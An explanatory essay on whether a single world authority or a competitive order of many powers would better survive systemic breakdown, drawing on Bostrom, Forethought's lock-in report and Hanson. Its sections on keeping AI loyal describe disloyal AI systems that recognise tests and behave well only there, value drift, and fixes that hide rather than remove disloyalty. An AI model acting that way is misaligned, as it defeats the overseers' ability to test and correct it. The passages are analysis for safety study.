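# Would a Singleton Resist Systemic Breakdown Better Than a Competitive World?

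## What a singleton is and what it means for an order to break down

In writing about humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Examples would be a world government with no independent state outside it, or an artificial intelligence too powerful for anyone to overrule. The alternative is a competitive order, in which there are several independent powers and none can overrule all the others, as in today's world of sovereign states. Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about which of the two would hold up better when leaders choose badly, when a plague or a war arrives, or when one failure sets off others. Some of that disagreement is about how the world works, but some arises because "singleton" and "breakdown" each cover several different things.

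### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed the term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. He writes that the top agency would have at least two powers. The first is that it could stop every threat to its survival or its supremacy, whether the threat came from inside or outside. The second is that it could effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and who holds which territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

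Bostrom's examples of singletons go beyond world governments. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. He also includes a case with no government, in which a single moral code spreads across the world. The code requires its followers to favour other followers, so once enough people have adopted it and can watch each other well enough to enforce it, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to make the whole world act towards common goals, Bostrom counts the code and its followers as one "agency" in a broad sense. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the concept, states the requirement even more loosely, saying that humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

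A singleton therefore need not be monolithic. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democracy, where many people pursue unrelated goals. A machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. It might even create variety deliberately. In an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) pointed out that a singleton could choose to contain a "tooth-and-claw ecology".

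This makes the boundary between a singleton and a competitive order hard to see, because both can contain fierce competition. They differ in whether anything stands above the competitors that could stop them. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on the same choice among machines, contrasts one AI that controls everything with a fairly stable balance among many AIs of roughly equal power. A companion essay, *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026), describes how the second state could turn into the first without conquest, as independent agents hand more and more of their thinking to larger networked systems until the whole behaves like the inside of a single mind. Such a world would become a singleton gradually, with no identifiable date for the change.

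Different kinds of singleton might also fail in different ways. A dictatorship depends on one person's judgement and on an orderly succession. A shared moral code has no capital city to capture and no leader to assassinate, but any flaw in it would be present everywhere. Anyone who claims that a singleton is fragile or robust should therefore say which kind they mean.

### The trouble with the first power

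If a singleton can by definition prevent every threat to its existence, asking whether it would survive seems pointless, because an order that fell could not have been a singleton.

On a strict reading, Bostrom's definition rules out the failures in dispute, because it requires a singleton to be able to prevent internal threats as well as external ones. One might reply that a singleton could be able to avoid ruin and still blunder into it, but a tendency to blunder is surely one of those internal threats.

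The assumption that a singleton never falls is easy to miss in more formal treatments. *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* idealises a singleton as an absorbing state, which the world can enter but never leave, so the chance that one exists grows over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitive world has a 1 percent chance each century of turning into a singleton. If no singleton ever falls, the chance that one exists after n centuries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent after a hundred centuries and more than 99 percent after five hundred. (The essay allows that entry may be so rare that a singleton remains unlikely.) If singletons also have a 4 percent chance each century of returning to a competitive world, the world spends 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, of its time under a singleton in the long run. The results differ because of the singleton's hazard rate, the chance that it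 fails in the next period if it has survived so far. Defining a singleton as an absorbing state sets that rate to zero, while the debate is about whether the rate would be anywhere near zero.

The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) raises another objection to the first power. An inevitable threat is one that will eliminate an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat would eliminate every possible agency. Candidates include the heat death of the universe, the exhaustion of some essential resource, and the decay of the vacuum into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. If even one of these is real, no agency can prevent all threats to itself, so nothing satisfies Bostrom's wording. This objection to the wording seems right, but it helps little in comparing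 a singleton with a competitive order, because the end of the universe would destroy rival powers too. It also doesn't apply to coups, rebellions and bad policy, since an agency might be able to prevent any of them.

Bostrom's own texts suggest that "singleton" is better read as not implying permanence. In 1998 he defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and whose behaviour is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. This definition doesn't rule out decay from within. He then claimed that a *permanent* singleton would form before long, and the word "permanent" would be redundant if singletons were permanent by definition. He kept some of this caution in his 2005 note, where he wrote that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", and tied that possibility to surveillance, mind control and other security technologies good enough to stop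 internal challengers from emerging.

So it makes sense to treat the first power as something an order has at a particular time. An order has supremacy today if it can defeat the threats it faces today. It is then an open question whether a real order that had gained supremacy would keep it through new technologies, changes of leadership and its own mistakes, and evidence can help answer it.

### Three questions about survival

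Whether the order survives is a separate question from whether the civilisation under it avoids disaster, and from whether that civilisation could recover if disaster came. The three questions can have different answers, though people tend to confuse them.

Imagine a government that controls every granary. When the harvest fails, it feeds its soldiers and officials first, and much of the population starves. The people with the most reason to rebel are also the weakest, so the government ends the famine as secure as it began. This order is a success if judged by its hold on power. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a glossary entry on a forum about rationality and AI, allows for an extreme case in which a singleton destroys civilisation on coming to power and continues to exist without it.

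A singleton can also end without a systemic breakdown, which is the failure of a whole system's essential functions rather than of some of its parts. Suppose the regions of a world federation vote to dissolve it, and it complies. The singleton no longer exists, but the trains still run and the hospitals stay open. The federation was only one part of the system, and the essential functions did not depend on it.

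Recovery needs separate treatment because a collapse may not be final. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers from a cycle of collapse and recovery. He suggests that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, perhaps one that followed a nuclear war. Anyone who predicts permanent collapse therefore needs to explain what would prevent rebuilding. A singleton might prevent it if the agency that caused the disaster kept enough power to block repairs. The granary government is a small example, because the same people still decide where the grain goes.

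Bostrom's scheme also includes a failure without collapse, which he calls plateauing. Progress flattens out far below what humanity could have achieved, for example because a stable global regime blocks further technological change. Everyone might be well fed under such a regime. Bostrom thinks the present speed of change makes this danger look less imminent, and that a plateau is less likely to last over longer periods. But he would class a lasting plateau as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. It would be a case of lock-in, a state in which an important feature of the long-term future has become very unlikely to change. A regime that maintained such a plateau would rate as highly resilient if resilience were measured only by how long an order stays in power.

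Robustness is the ability to keep essential functions going under errors and shocks, and recovery is the restoration of those functions after they have failed. An order can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, a regime that has removed every alternative to itself may withstand ordinary shocks very well but leave nobody able to take over after an extraordinary one.

### How parts fail together

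Any large system loses parts all the time. Breakdown comes when many parts fail together, and engineers distinguish two ways in which that happens.

In a cascade, the failure of one part causes others to fail. A driver on a motorway brakes too late and hits the car in front, the next driver hits both, and soon there is a pile-up. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail because they share a flaw or suffer the same shock, as when a power cut stops two alarm clocks plugged into the mains. The test is whether the second part would have failed if the first had held. The second clock would have stopped anyway, but most of the cars in the pile-up would not have crashed.

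The categories overlap in some cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a failure common-cause whenever one identifiable cause disables at least two pieces of equipment, and its list of causes includes an unintended cascade from elsewhere in the plant. The power cut that stopped the clocks may have been the last step of a cascade in the electricity grid.

The two kinds of failure call for different protection. The main remedy for a cascade is containment, which means keeping a failure inside the part where it began, as longer gaps between cars do on the motorway. Containment doesn't help with the clocks, because nothing passes from one to the other.

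Buying more clocks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. Redundancy means having more copies of a part than normal operation needs, such as a second alarm clock. If each clock fails on 1 night in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 night in 10,000. But if a fifth of each clock's failures come from power cuts that hit both at once, both fail on roughly 1 night in 500, about twenty times as often. Adding more mains clocks cannot push the figure below 1 in 500. This is why the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a textbook chapter, warns that classical reliability models may dangerously underestimate risk.

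Diversity, which means having parts that differ enough not to share the same flaws, helps protect against common-cause failures. A wind-up alarm clock beside the mains clock will still ring during a power cut. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States explains the logic in a study of such failures, using reactor control systems. A common-cause failure requires a hidden fault in several components and a trigger that activates it in all of them, with too little time between the failures for repair. A component with a different design may not contain the fault. But the designs must really differ, and the laboratory cites guidance from the US nuclear regulator that two manufacturers' names on the equipment are generally not enough to establish this. Even with diversity, designers cannot be sure that they have found every combination of fault and trigger, and a system that avoids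 common elements everywhere can become so complicated that it is unreliable.

The number of powers in a world order tells us little about its diversity. Ten rival states that all plant the same strain of wheat could all lose their crop to the same disease, while a singleton could plant ten strains. It could also keep spare power stations, separate grids and rival research institutes. The one thing it cannot have, by definition, is a second authority able to overrule the first. Its top agency can include many decision-makers, as a court has several judges, but they must eventually issue a single decision, which applies everywhere the agency has power.

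### The two positions

Those who expect a singleton to be more resilient see rivalry as the main source of danger. Independent powers get into arms races and wars that none of them wants, and a single agency could stop this. If advanced AI ran or secured that agency, the agency might also last for a very long time. Bostrom adds that a good singleton could keep different societies and regions within itself as insurance against its own errors.

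Their opponents expect every authority to make a ruinous mistake eventually. Among rivals, such a mistake tends to stay local, and the others can correct or outlast it, whereas a singleton, as Bostrom himself concedes, puts all the eggs in one basket. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post defending many centres of power, adds that one supreme institution would tend to stagnate and would attract ruthless people to the top. On this view, a long calm under a singleton is poor evidence of health, because the order's ability to adapt may be declining.

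## The case that one AI-run order could last

Every government so far has depended on people, who die, change their minds and sometimes change sides. If machines with stable goals did a government's work instead, many of the usual causes of a regime's fall might disappear. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman from the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build an institution that competently pursues any of a wide range of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

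The institution would have to preserve a record of its goals, build AI systems that pursue them, stop those systems from drifting towards other goals, survive natural disasters, and suppress anyone who tried to overthrow it. Failure at any of these would end the institution or turn it into a different one. The paper argues only that this is feasible, and discusses just briefly whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

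### What the argument assumes

The authors define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They have roughly human-level systems in mind, because the argument doesn't seem to depend on superintelligence and human-level intelligence is easier to reason about. They also allow for a delay between the first AGI and the first systems stable enough for the purpose.

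The argument depends on solving the alignment problem, that is, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Forethought concedes that nobody has a solution yet, and that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. It nevertheless suspects that enough time and effort would produce one. Designers might make a machine more single-minded than humans, who always have desires of their own, such as status or sex. They could also test it in simulated emergencies and perhaps read its thoughts. If alignment fails and people go on building more capable AI anyway, Forethought expects misaligned machines to eventually rule the world. That would be a disaster for humanity, but it wouldn't support the case for a durable singleton, since the machines might have conflicting goals and fight each other.

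The institution must also already have uncontested military and economic dominance and want to keep it, which effectively makes it a singleton. The paper doesn't describe in detail how it would reach this position, but supposes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers might agree to create it. The argument therefore applies to an order that already exists. Anyone deciding whether to aim for a singleton would also have to consider the dangers of establishing one, which might include a war.

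### Copying a goal without error

When a founder writes down rules, later readers have to guess what those rules mean in situations nobody foresaw. Forethought gives the example of the Bible. Its authors still influence the world, far more than people who lived before writing, but nobody can find out what they would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create.

An AI-run institution could preserve its goal by storing a mind instead of a text. The goal could be a ban on certain weapons, a guarantee of democratic decisions or reverence for a particular religion. The institution might keep a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does, and ask it for rulings. Or it might keep an AI system that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. The goal is then stored as a large digital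 file, which the institution has to keep from changing.

Hardware faults occasionally corrupt a stored digit. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy gets a digit wrong with probability 0.1 (real hardware is far more reliable) and that the errors are independent. With three copies, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. So the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single copy. Five copies reduce this to about 0.9 percent and seven to about 0.3 percent. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by roughly two thirds, so a modest number of copies can make errors extremely rare. Other codes need less space. According to the noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, under certain assumptions a sender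 can make the chance of error in a sufficiently long message as small as desired by lengthening the message by a constant factor.

The institution also has to compute with what it stores, and a mistake in an early step can spoil every later one. To prevent this, it can run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. If a calculation has w steps and should fail at most 1 time in 100, it is enough for each step to fail with probability at most 1 in 100w. The failure rate of a vote falls exponentially with the number of pieces of hardware, so the number needed per step grows only in proportion to log w. The whole calculation therefore needs on the order of w log w operations, a result that Forethought traces to work by von Neumann in 1952 and Pippenger in 1990. For example, lengthening a calculation from a million steps to a trillion multiplies the operations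 by about two million, compared with one million for an unprotected calculation. The parts that count the votes can fail too, but a suitable design makes this unlikely to affect much of the hardware.

All of these results depend on errors being independent. That is a reasonable assumption for stray hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. The proposed solution is to keep copies on different continents, and eventually on different planets, and to replace any that an accident destroys. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase the goal.

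Keeping copies far apart doesn't help with a flaw in the original file, because error correction preserves a mistaken goal as faithfully as a good one. Voting among the copies makes errors more likely if each copy is more likely to be wrong than right. If each copy errs independently with probability 0.6, a majority of three is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

### Keeping the machines loyal

Preserving the file might be enough if an AI system's goals were a separate part of the system that learning couldn't alter. Such a design may be possible. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI systems resemble humans in this respect, new experiences could occasionally change what they want. An unintended change over time in the goals of an agent or institution is called value drift. The institution can't prevent it by forbidding its systems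 to learn, because they need to learn to do their jobs.

Forethought therefore suggests giving the most authority to the systems that have learned the least. When a hard question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of its original judge, tells it what it needs to know, and asks for a ruling. This copy has had no time to drift, but a slanted briefing could still mislead it. So the institution starts several copies, gives them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and has them compare their conclusions. They can also advise on how to brief further copies. If the rulings depend on which argument a judge heard first, something has gone wrong by the judges' own standards.

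Routine work is different because it often calls for experience. When a job needs little background, the institution can keep resetting its workers to a thoroughly tested state, which gives them less time to stray and gives testers shorter sequences of events to check. When a job needs long experience, less experienced systems can supervise. They may not understand every decision, but they might still be able to block a catastrophic one, especially with tools for reading the worker's thoughts. The institution also re-tests workers as they learn. In research, for instance, it would look for the smallest change to a trusted system that adds a necessary skill, then test the changed system before relying on it.

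Finally, the institution can give the same decision to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote. This removes drift that is effectively random, but not drift that the same experience causes in most of the voters.

It is also hard to tell drift from learning. A judge that turns against a medicine after learning it is poisonous hasn't changed its values. The authors propose giving a less-informed copy a faithful summary of what the better-informed one wants to do, and asking whether this breaks a rule that the copy never wanted broken. They admit that it is usually easy to make a good decision sound terrible by leaving out a crucial fact. The institution would need either a strict definition of "faithful" or a very high bar for acting on the copy's objection. A higher bar would protect more good decisions but also let more real drift through.

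For complex goals, the authors lean towards having a central system interpret the goal, with all the other systems intending to do what it wants. If systems in different places each interpreted the goal separately, they might slowly come to disagree, perhaps to the point of conflict. The authors acknowledge that a central interpreter would be a single point of failure, and suggest having several interpreters that settle their differences before any other system uses the interpretation.

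If an argument keeps unsettling the judges, the institution can refuse to think about it, choose an inferior but safe option, and use simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy altogether, or even technological progress, so that it never faced a case its founders hadn't considered. A goal that people would abandon if they reflected on it could then survive because nobody does. This is one of the better reasons to believe that an institution could prevent drift, but it would mean a permanent plateau, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. It might also leave the institution unable to escape Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

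### Testing for loyalty

Many of these measures depend on tests. For example, resetting a system to its original state removes any drift since then. But if the original was only pretending to be loyal and the tests missed this, the reset restores a disloyal system.

Forethought expects designers to catch bad systems by testing them in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones intended to provoke misbehaviour. But a disloyal system that can tell a simulation from real work has a reason to behave well in the simulation. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that existing models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. When a model recognises a test, its behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, though recognising the test doesn't make the model disloyal.

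How much this matters depends on whether each repeated test gives a disloyal system a new chance to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 system in 100 has become disloyal, and that a disloyal system has an 80 percent chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and is caught when it doesn't. Twenty tests will then miss only about 1 percent of disloyal systems. If instead half of the disloyal systems recognise every test and the other half recognise none, the first test catches half of them and further tests catch no more. A system that passes every test then still has about a 1 in 200 chance of being disloyal, down from 1 in 100 before testing.

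An institution that controlled everything its systems saw would have some advantages over today's testers. It could record real work situations and replay them exactly, making the test indistinguishable from the job. The most important situation to test, a real opportunity to seize power, would be harder to reproduce because the institution would have to fake one convincingly without ever having offered a real one. Reading a system's thoughts might solve this problem by revealing why it behaves well. The paper treats this as a possibility, but its argument seems to depend on it more than the cautious wording suggests.

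Repairing a disloyal system raises a related problem. The authors expect that the institution could usually find out why a system had gone wrong and modify its design. But engineers who keep modifying a system until it passes a test may have removed the disloyalty, or only the signs of it that the test detects. They can't find out which by repeating the same test. They would at least need other tests that they had never used to guide repairs, and the system must not be able to recognise those tests either.

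### Surviving disasters and suppressing challengers

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk that natural disasters will cause human extinction or unrecoverable collapse this century at around 1 in 10,000. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of surviving a million years, or 10,000 centuries, would be 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, which is about 37 percent. So an institution expected to last millions of years would have to withstand natural disasters better than today's civilisation can.

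Forethought gives several reasons to expect this. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust would block sunlight, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. Biological plagues wouldn't affect them. Computer viruses could, but error correction would nearly eliminate the random copying mistakes that allow biological viruses to evolve, and the institution could stop people from writing new computer viruses. In one or two billion years, changes in the sun will kill all complex life on Earth, so to last longer the institution would probably have to settle other solar systems. Its settlements might be too far apart to communicate, but they could be given identical goals and a preset rule for resolving any differences when they met.

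An AI-run order could survive a plague that killed every human, because its machines would not depend on humans. An institution with humane goals would try to prevent such a plague, and the authors think future technology would probably make prevention much easier.

An AI-run order would also be harder for people to challenge. Ordinary rulers need soldiers, tax collectors and power-station workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, withdrawing human labour would do the institution little harm, so opponents would have to attack it. The institution could watch for attacks, in the extreme case by assigning one AI system to each person. In 2022, renting computing power probably equal to or greater than that of a human brain cost an estimated 10 dollars an hour, or about 88,000 dollars a year for each person watched. But the price of computing has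 historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Ten more years at those rates would bring the annual cost to between 300 and 15,000 dollars, and AGI might also make the world much richer and so better able to afford it.

The authors doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would need to control access to weapons, stop people from leaving its territory and returning as rivals, and possibly limit the spread of some ideas. It might also need to ban any AI more advanced than its own, because its monitors might not understand what a more capable system was doing. An institution could impose these controls and prevent coups while still letting the population change its policies by voting.

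### Why earlier regimes fell

No state has lasted anything like a million years. The case for a lasting AI-run order is that the main causes of past instability could disappear, which would make this history weak evidence against it.

A world government would have no outsiders to fear, at least on Earth. Many states have fallen to invaders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

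Another cause is succession, because new leaders often have new ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't have to age, and spare copies would protect them against assassination. However, Forethought also mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and immortality alone would do little to prolong a regime.

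New technologies can change both what people believe and who has power. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. This source of change would end once a civilisation had invented every major technology. The paper considers it implausible that, even before then, an invention would help a powerless faction enough to defeat a dominant one. It allows that an invention could force the institution to sacrifice one of its aims. Suppose the institution wants to keep power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology makes the population want a different government, the institution can't do all three.

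According to this argument, an AI-run order might also be harder to overthrow. Some rebellions succeed because the army or the police join in or stand aside, which loyal machines wouldn't do. Others succeed because the rebels are strong enough to beat forces that stay loyal to the government, and a large enough military advantage would prevent that.

The solutions to the problems of succession and rebellion both depend on AI systems staying loyal. People in armies and civil services have different motives, and when part of an army rebels, another part often stays loyal. If one AI design served as the army, the police and the ruler's successors, a single alignment failure could bring back several of the old dangers at once.

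### How confident the authors are

The authors consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and are somewhat less sure of those about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so while stagnating completely. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would require space travel and leave more time for unexpected physical events or a meeting with aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible. They also believe the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent that it is feasible. These estimates concern whether someone could build such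 a society, not whether anyone will or whether the first attempt would work.

For an institution to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, its risk of ending must average about 1 in 100,000 per century. For a trillion years, the risk must average about 1 in 100 billion per century. Nobody could observe an institution for long enough to measure such low rates, so confidence that it will last has to come from reasoning about its design. If that reasoning overlooks a source of drift with even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin per century, the institution would probably end within a few hundred thousand years. The institution wouldn't need this much stability at the start. It could aim to last a few decades, use them to improve its methods, and extend its expected lifespan in stages. That makes the project easier to begin, but each stage has to go well enough for the next one to happen.

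The authors' main uncertainty about suppressing challengers concerns cybersecurity. They allow that some hacks might cause worldwide problems if power were centralised but not if it were decentralised. This is probably their most important concession for a comparison with a competitive order. Spreading copies across the Earth protects them against earthquakes, but an attacker who finds a flaw in their common software might reach them all.

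### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal machines would have permanent values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but he says it "consistently rots". He sees good reasons to doubt that AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning couldn't change.

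Forethought has a partial reply, because its argument doesn't rely on immortality or on a separate module. A city can't wake its founders to ask whether they approve of its latest policy, but an institution that had stored its founders' minds could consult them at any time. This would work well if the founders still recognised the world, but if it had changed too much, they would need so much explanation that the briefing itself might determine their answer.

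Hanson had already debated the decay of software with the computer scientist Daniel Lemire. In *Why Does Software Rot?* he defends the hypothesis that systems which adapt to particular contexts tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. Lemire had offered counterexamples in 2015. The core of the Linux operating system began as a way to run Unix on one type of personal computer, and heavy updating has since made it flexible enough to run much of the internet. Java programmers still use a programming interface from 1998 or earlier, which Lemire says has also become more flexible with updates. Hanson replies that such systems last because their basic architecture suits a stable problem, so programmers can add to them without changing the core, but that programmers mostly have to start again when a new environment calls for a different architecture.

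If Hanson is right, a singleton that had frozen technology might be fairly safe from decay, because its problems would stay the same. One that kept growing and settling new solar systems would be in more danger. Resetting its AI systems wouldn't obviously help, because the institution's own design might no longer suit its circumstances. Hanson remarks in *What Makes Stuff Rot?* that most computer systems are eventually replaced wholesale. A singleton could in theory plan its own replacement, but it would have to give up the arrangements it had built to resist change.

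Hanson is also sceptical that one power would win permanent control, because immortal agents can compete indefinitely, as biologists until recently thought bacteria did. The only route in MacAskill's book that he finds remotely adequate is "foom", in which a single AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Forethought's argument doesn't require foom, since the major powers could create the institution by agreement. But whether they would agree is also doubtful, and Forethought itself regards coordination as a much larger obstacle than cost.

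Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, responds to a critique on Hanson's blog that competition between societies would keep the world changing. He accepts that technology seems less likely to remove competition than to remove other sources of instability, such as ageing, since even a government with complete control at home can be attacked from abroad. But he thinks competition might end anyway. If AI caused an explosion of scientific progress, a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of technological advantage, and one power might take over. Alternatively, the major powers might divide the galaxy and commit to leaving each other alone. Settlements in space might also be easier to defend than to attack.

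Only the first of these outcomes is a singleton, so even if Karnofsky is right that military competition could end, a lasting order might not need a single ruler. He says he is far from confident about the whole subject.

Hanson adds that any power that came to dominate Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Forethought also makes an exception for aliens, and competition that far off doesn't affect the claim about millions of years.

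Despite these doubts, Hanson takes the danger of lasting central rule seriously. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition between value systems for a while, so that humanity can reflect before anything becomes permanent. Hanson replies that a central power able to do this might itself make the world's values permanent, and he expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

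## The case that rivalry causes breakdown

An AI-run order might last a very long time, but that is only an advantage if it prevents disasters that rival powers would cause. Bostrom argues that it could, because every singleton can solve global coordination problems. In these problems, each party does what suits it best, and all end up worse off than if someone had been able to constrain them. His examples include arms races, a race to colonise space, and evolutionary pressures that push the world towards outcomes nobody wants.

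### A race between two powers

Suppose two powers, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's value first and B's second. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. So whatever B does, A does better by arming, and the same is true of B. Both arm and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

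If an authority imposes a fine of 1.5 on any power that arms, the payoff from arming falls from 4 to 2.5 against an unarmed rival and from 2 to 0.5 against an armed one. Each power now does better by holding back, so neither arms and the authority never has to impose the fine. Any fine above 1 works, provided that the authority can detect the weapon and neither power can defy the authority.

The loss from 3 to 2 doesn't require a war, since weapons cost money even if nobody uses them. A race can also make people accept risks they would never accept alone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and further calculations indicated that it wouldn't. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that ten more years of study could have resolved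 the uncertainty. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

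### Competition that changes the competitors

Some competition lasts long enough to change who is competing. Bostrom cites a model by Hanson that predicts that, without a singleton, a race to colonise space would burn up unowned resources. Settlers who didn't put all their resources into expansion would spread more slowly than those who did, and might eventually own almost nothing.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same amount of land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Nobody at the time could have organised a worldwide decision to keep hunting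 and gathering, even if most people would have preferred it.

A singleton, such as a world government, could change what competition rewards, for example by banning a profitable practice everywhere at once. Assadi names two other conditions that might have the same result: strong cooperation among many powers, or a military advantage for defenders so great that each community could ignore its competitors. If none of the three holds, he finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future. To illustrate with invented numbers, say a world government has a 30 percent chance of forming, strong cooperation has a 40 percent chance if it doesn't, and defenders have a 50 percent chance of gaining a large enough advantage if neither happens. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability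 is at least that high.

Rich countries today seem free to do many uncompetitive things. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that this freedom may be temporary, because it depends on incomes being far above subsistence and on technology changing too quickly for selection to favour any one set of practices for long. He leaves open whether a future that nobody chose would be bad. Farming fits poorly with the claim that rivalry causes breakdown, because it made many lives worse but supported far larger societies. Evolutionary pressure would cause a systemic breakdown only if the winning practices could not keep essential functions going, or kept them going for machines but not for people.

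### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back, because it can't un-invent a technology.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost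 to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his best-known illustration, Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 potential bombers in a world of eight billion people.

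Making people kinder would help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation might reduce the risk that they do so with a new weapon by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers the weapon would require. It might take thousands, or just one. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall within any of six orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers reduces their number by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which lowers the chance of devastation by 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points. If the range is three orders of magnitude, the reduction is 10 points.

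In an extreme version of the policing Bostrom considers, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene before an attack. He calculates that if this cost 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Every state would have to take part, because a single country that refused could shelter someone preparing a pandemic. He therefore thinks some dangers would require strong global governance as well as strong policing.

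In other cases, states are the danger. If nuclear submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever superpower struck first in the Cold War might have survived almost unharmed, and fear of being struck first could have been enough to start a war. The danger might also come from billions of small acts. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary emissions could warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees, and each country would still be tempted to leave emissions cuts to others. An authority over all states could forbid a first strike and enforce the cuts.

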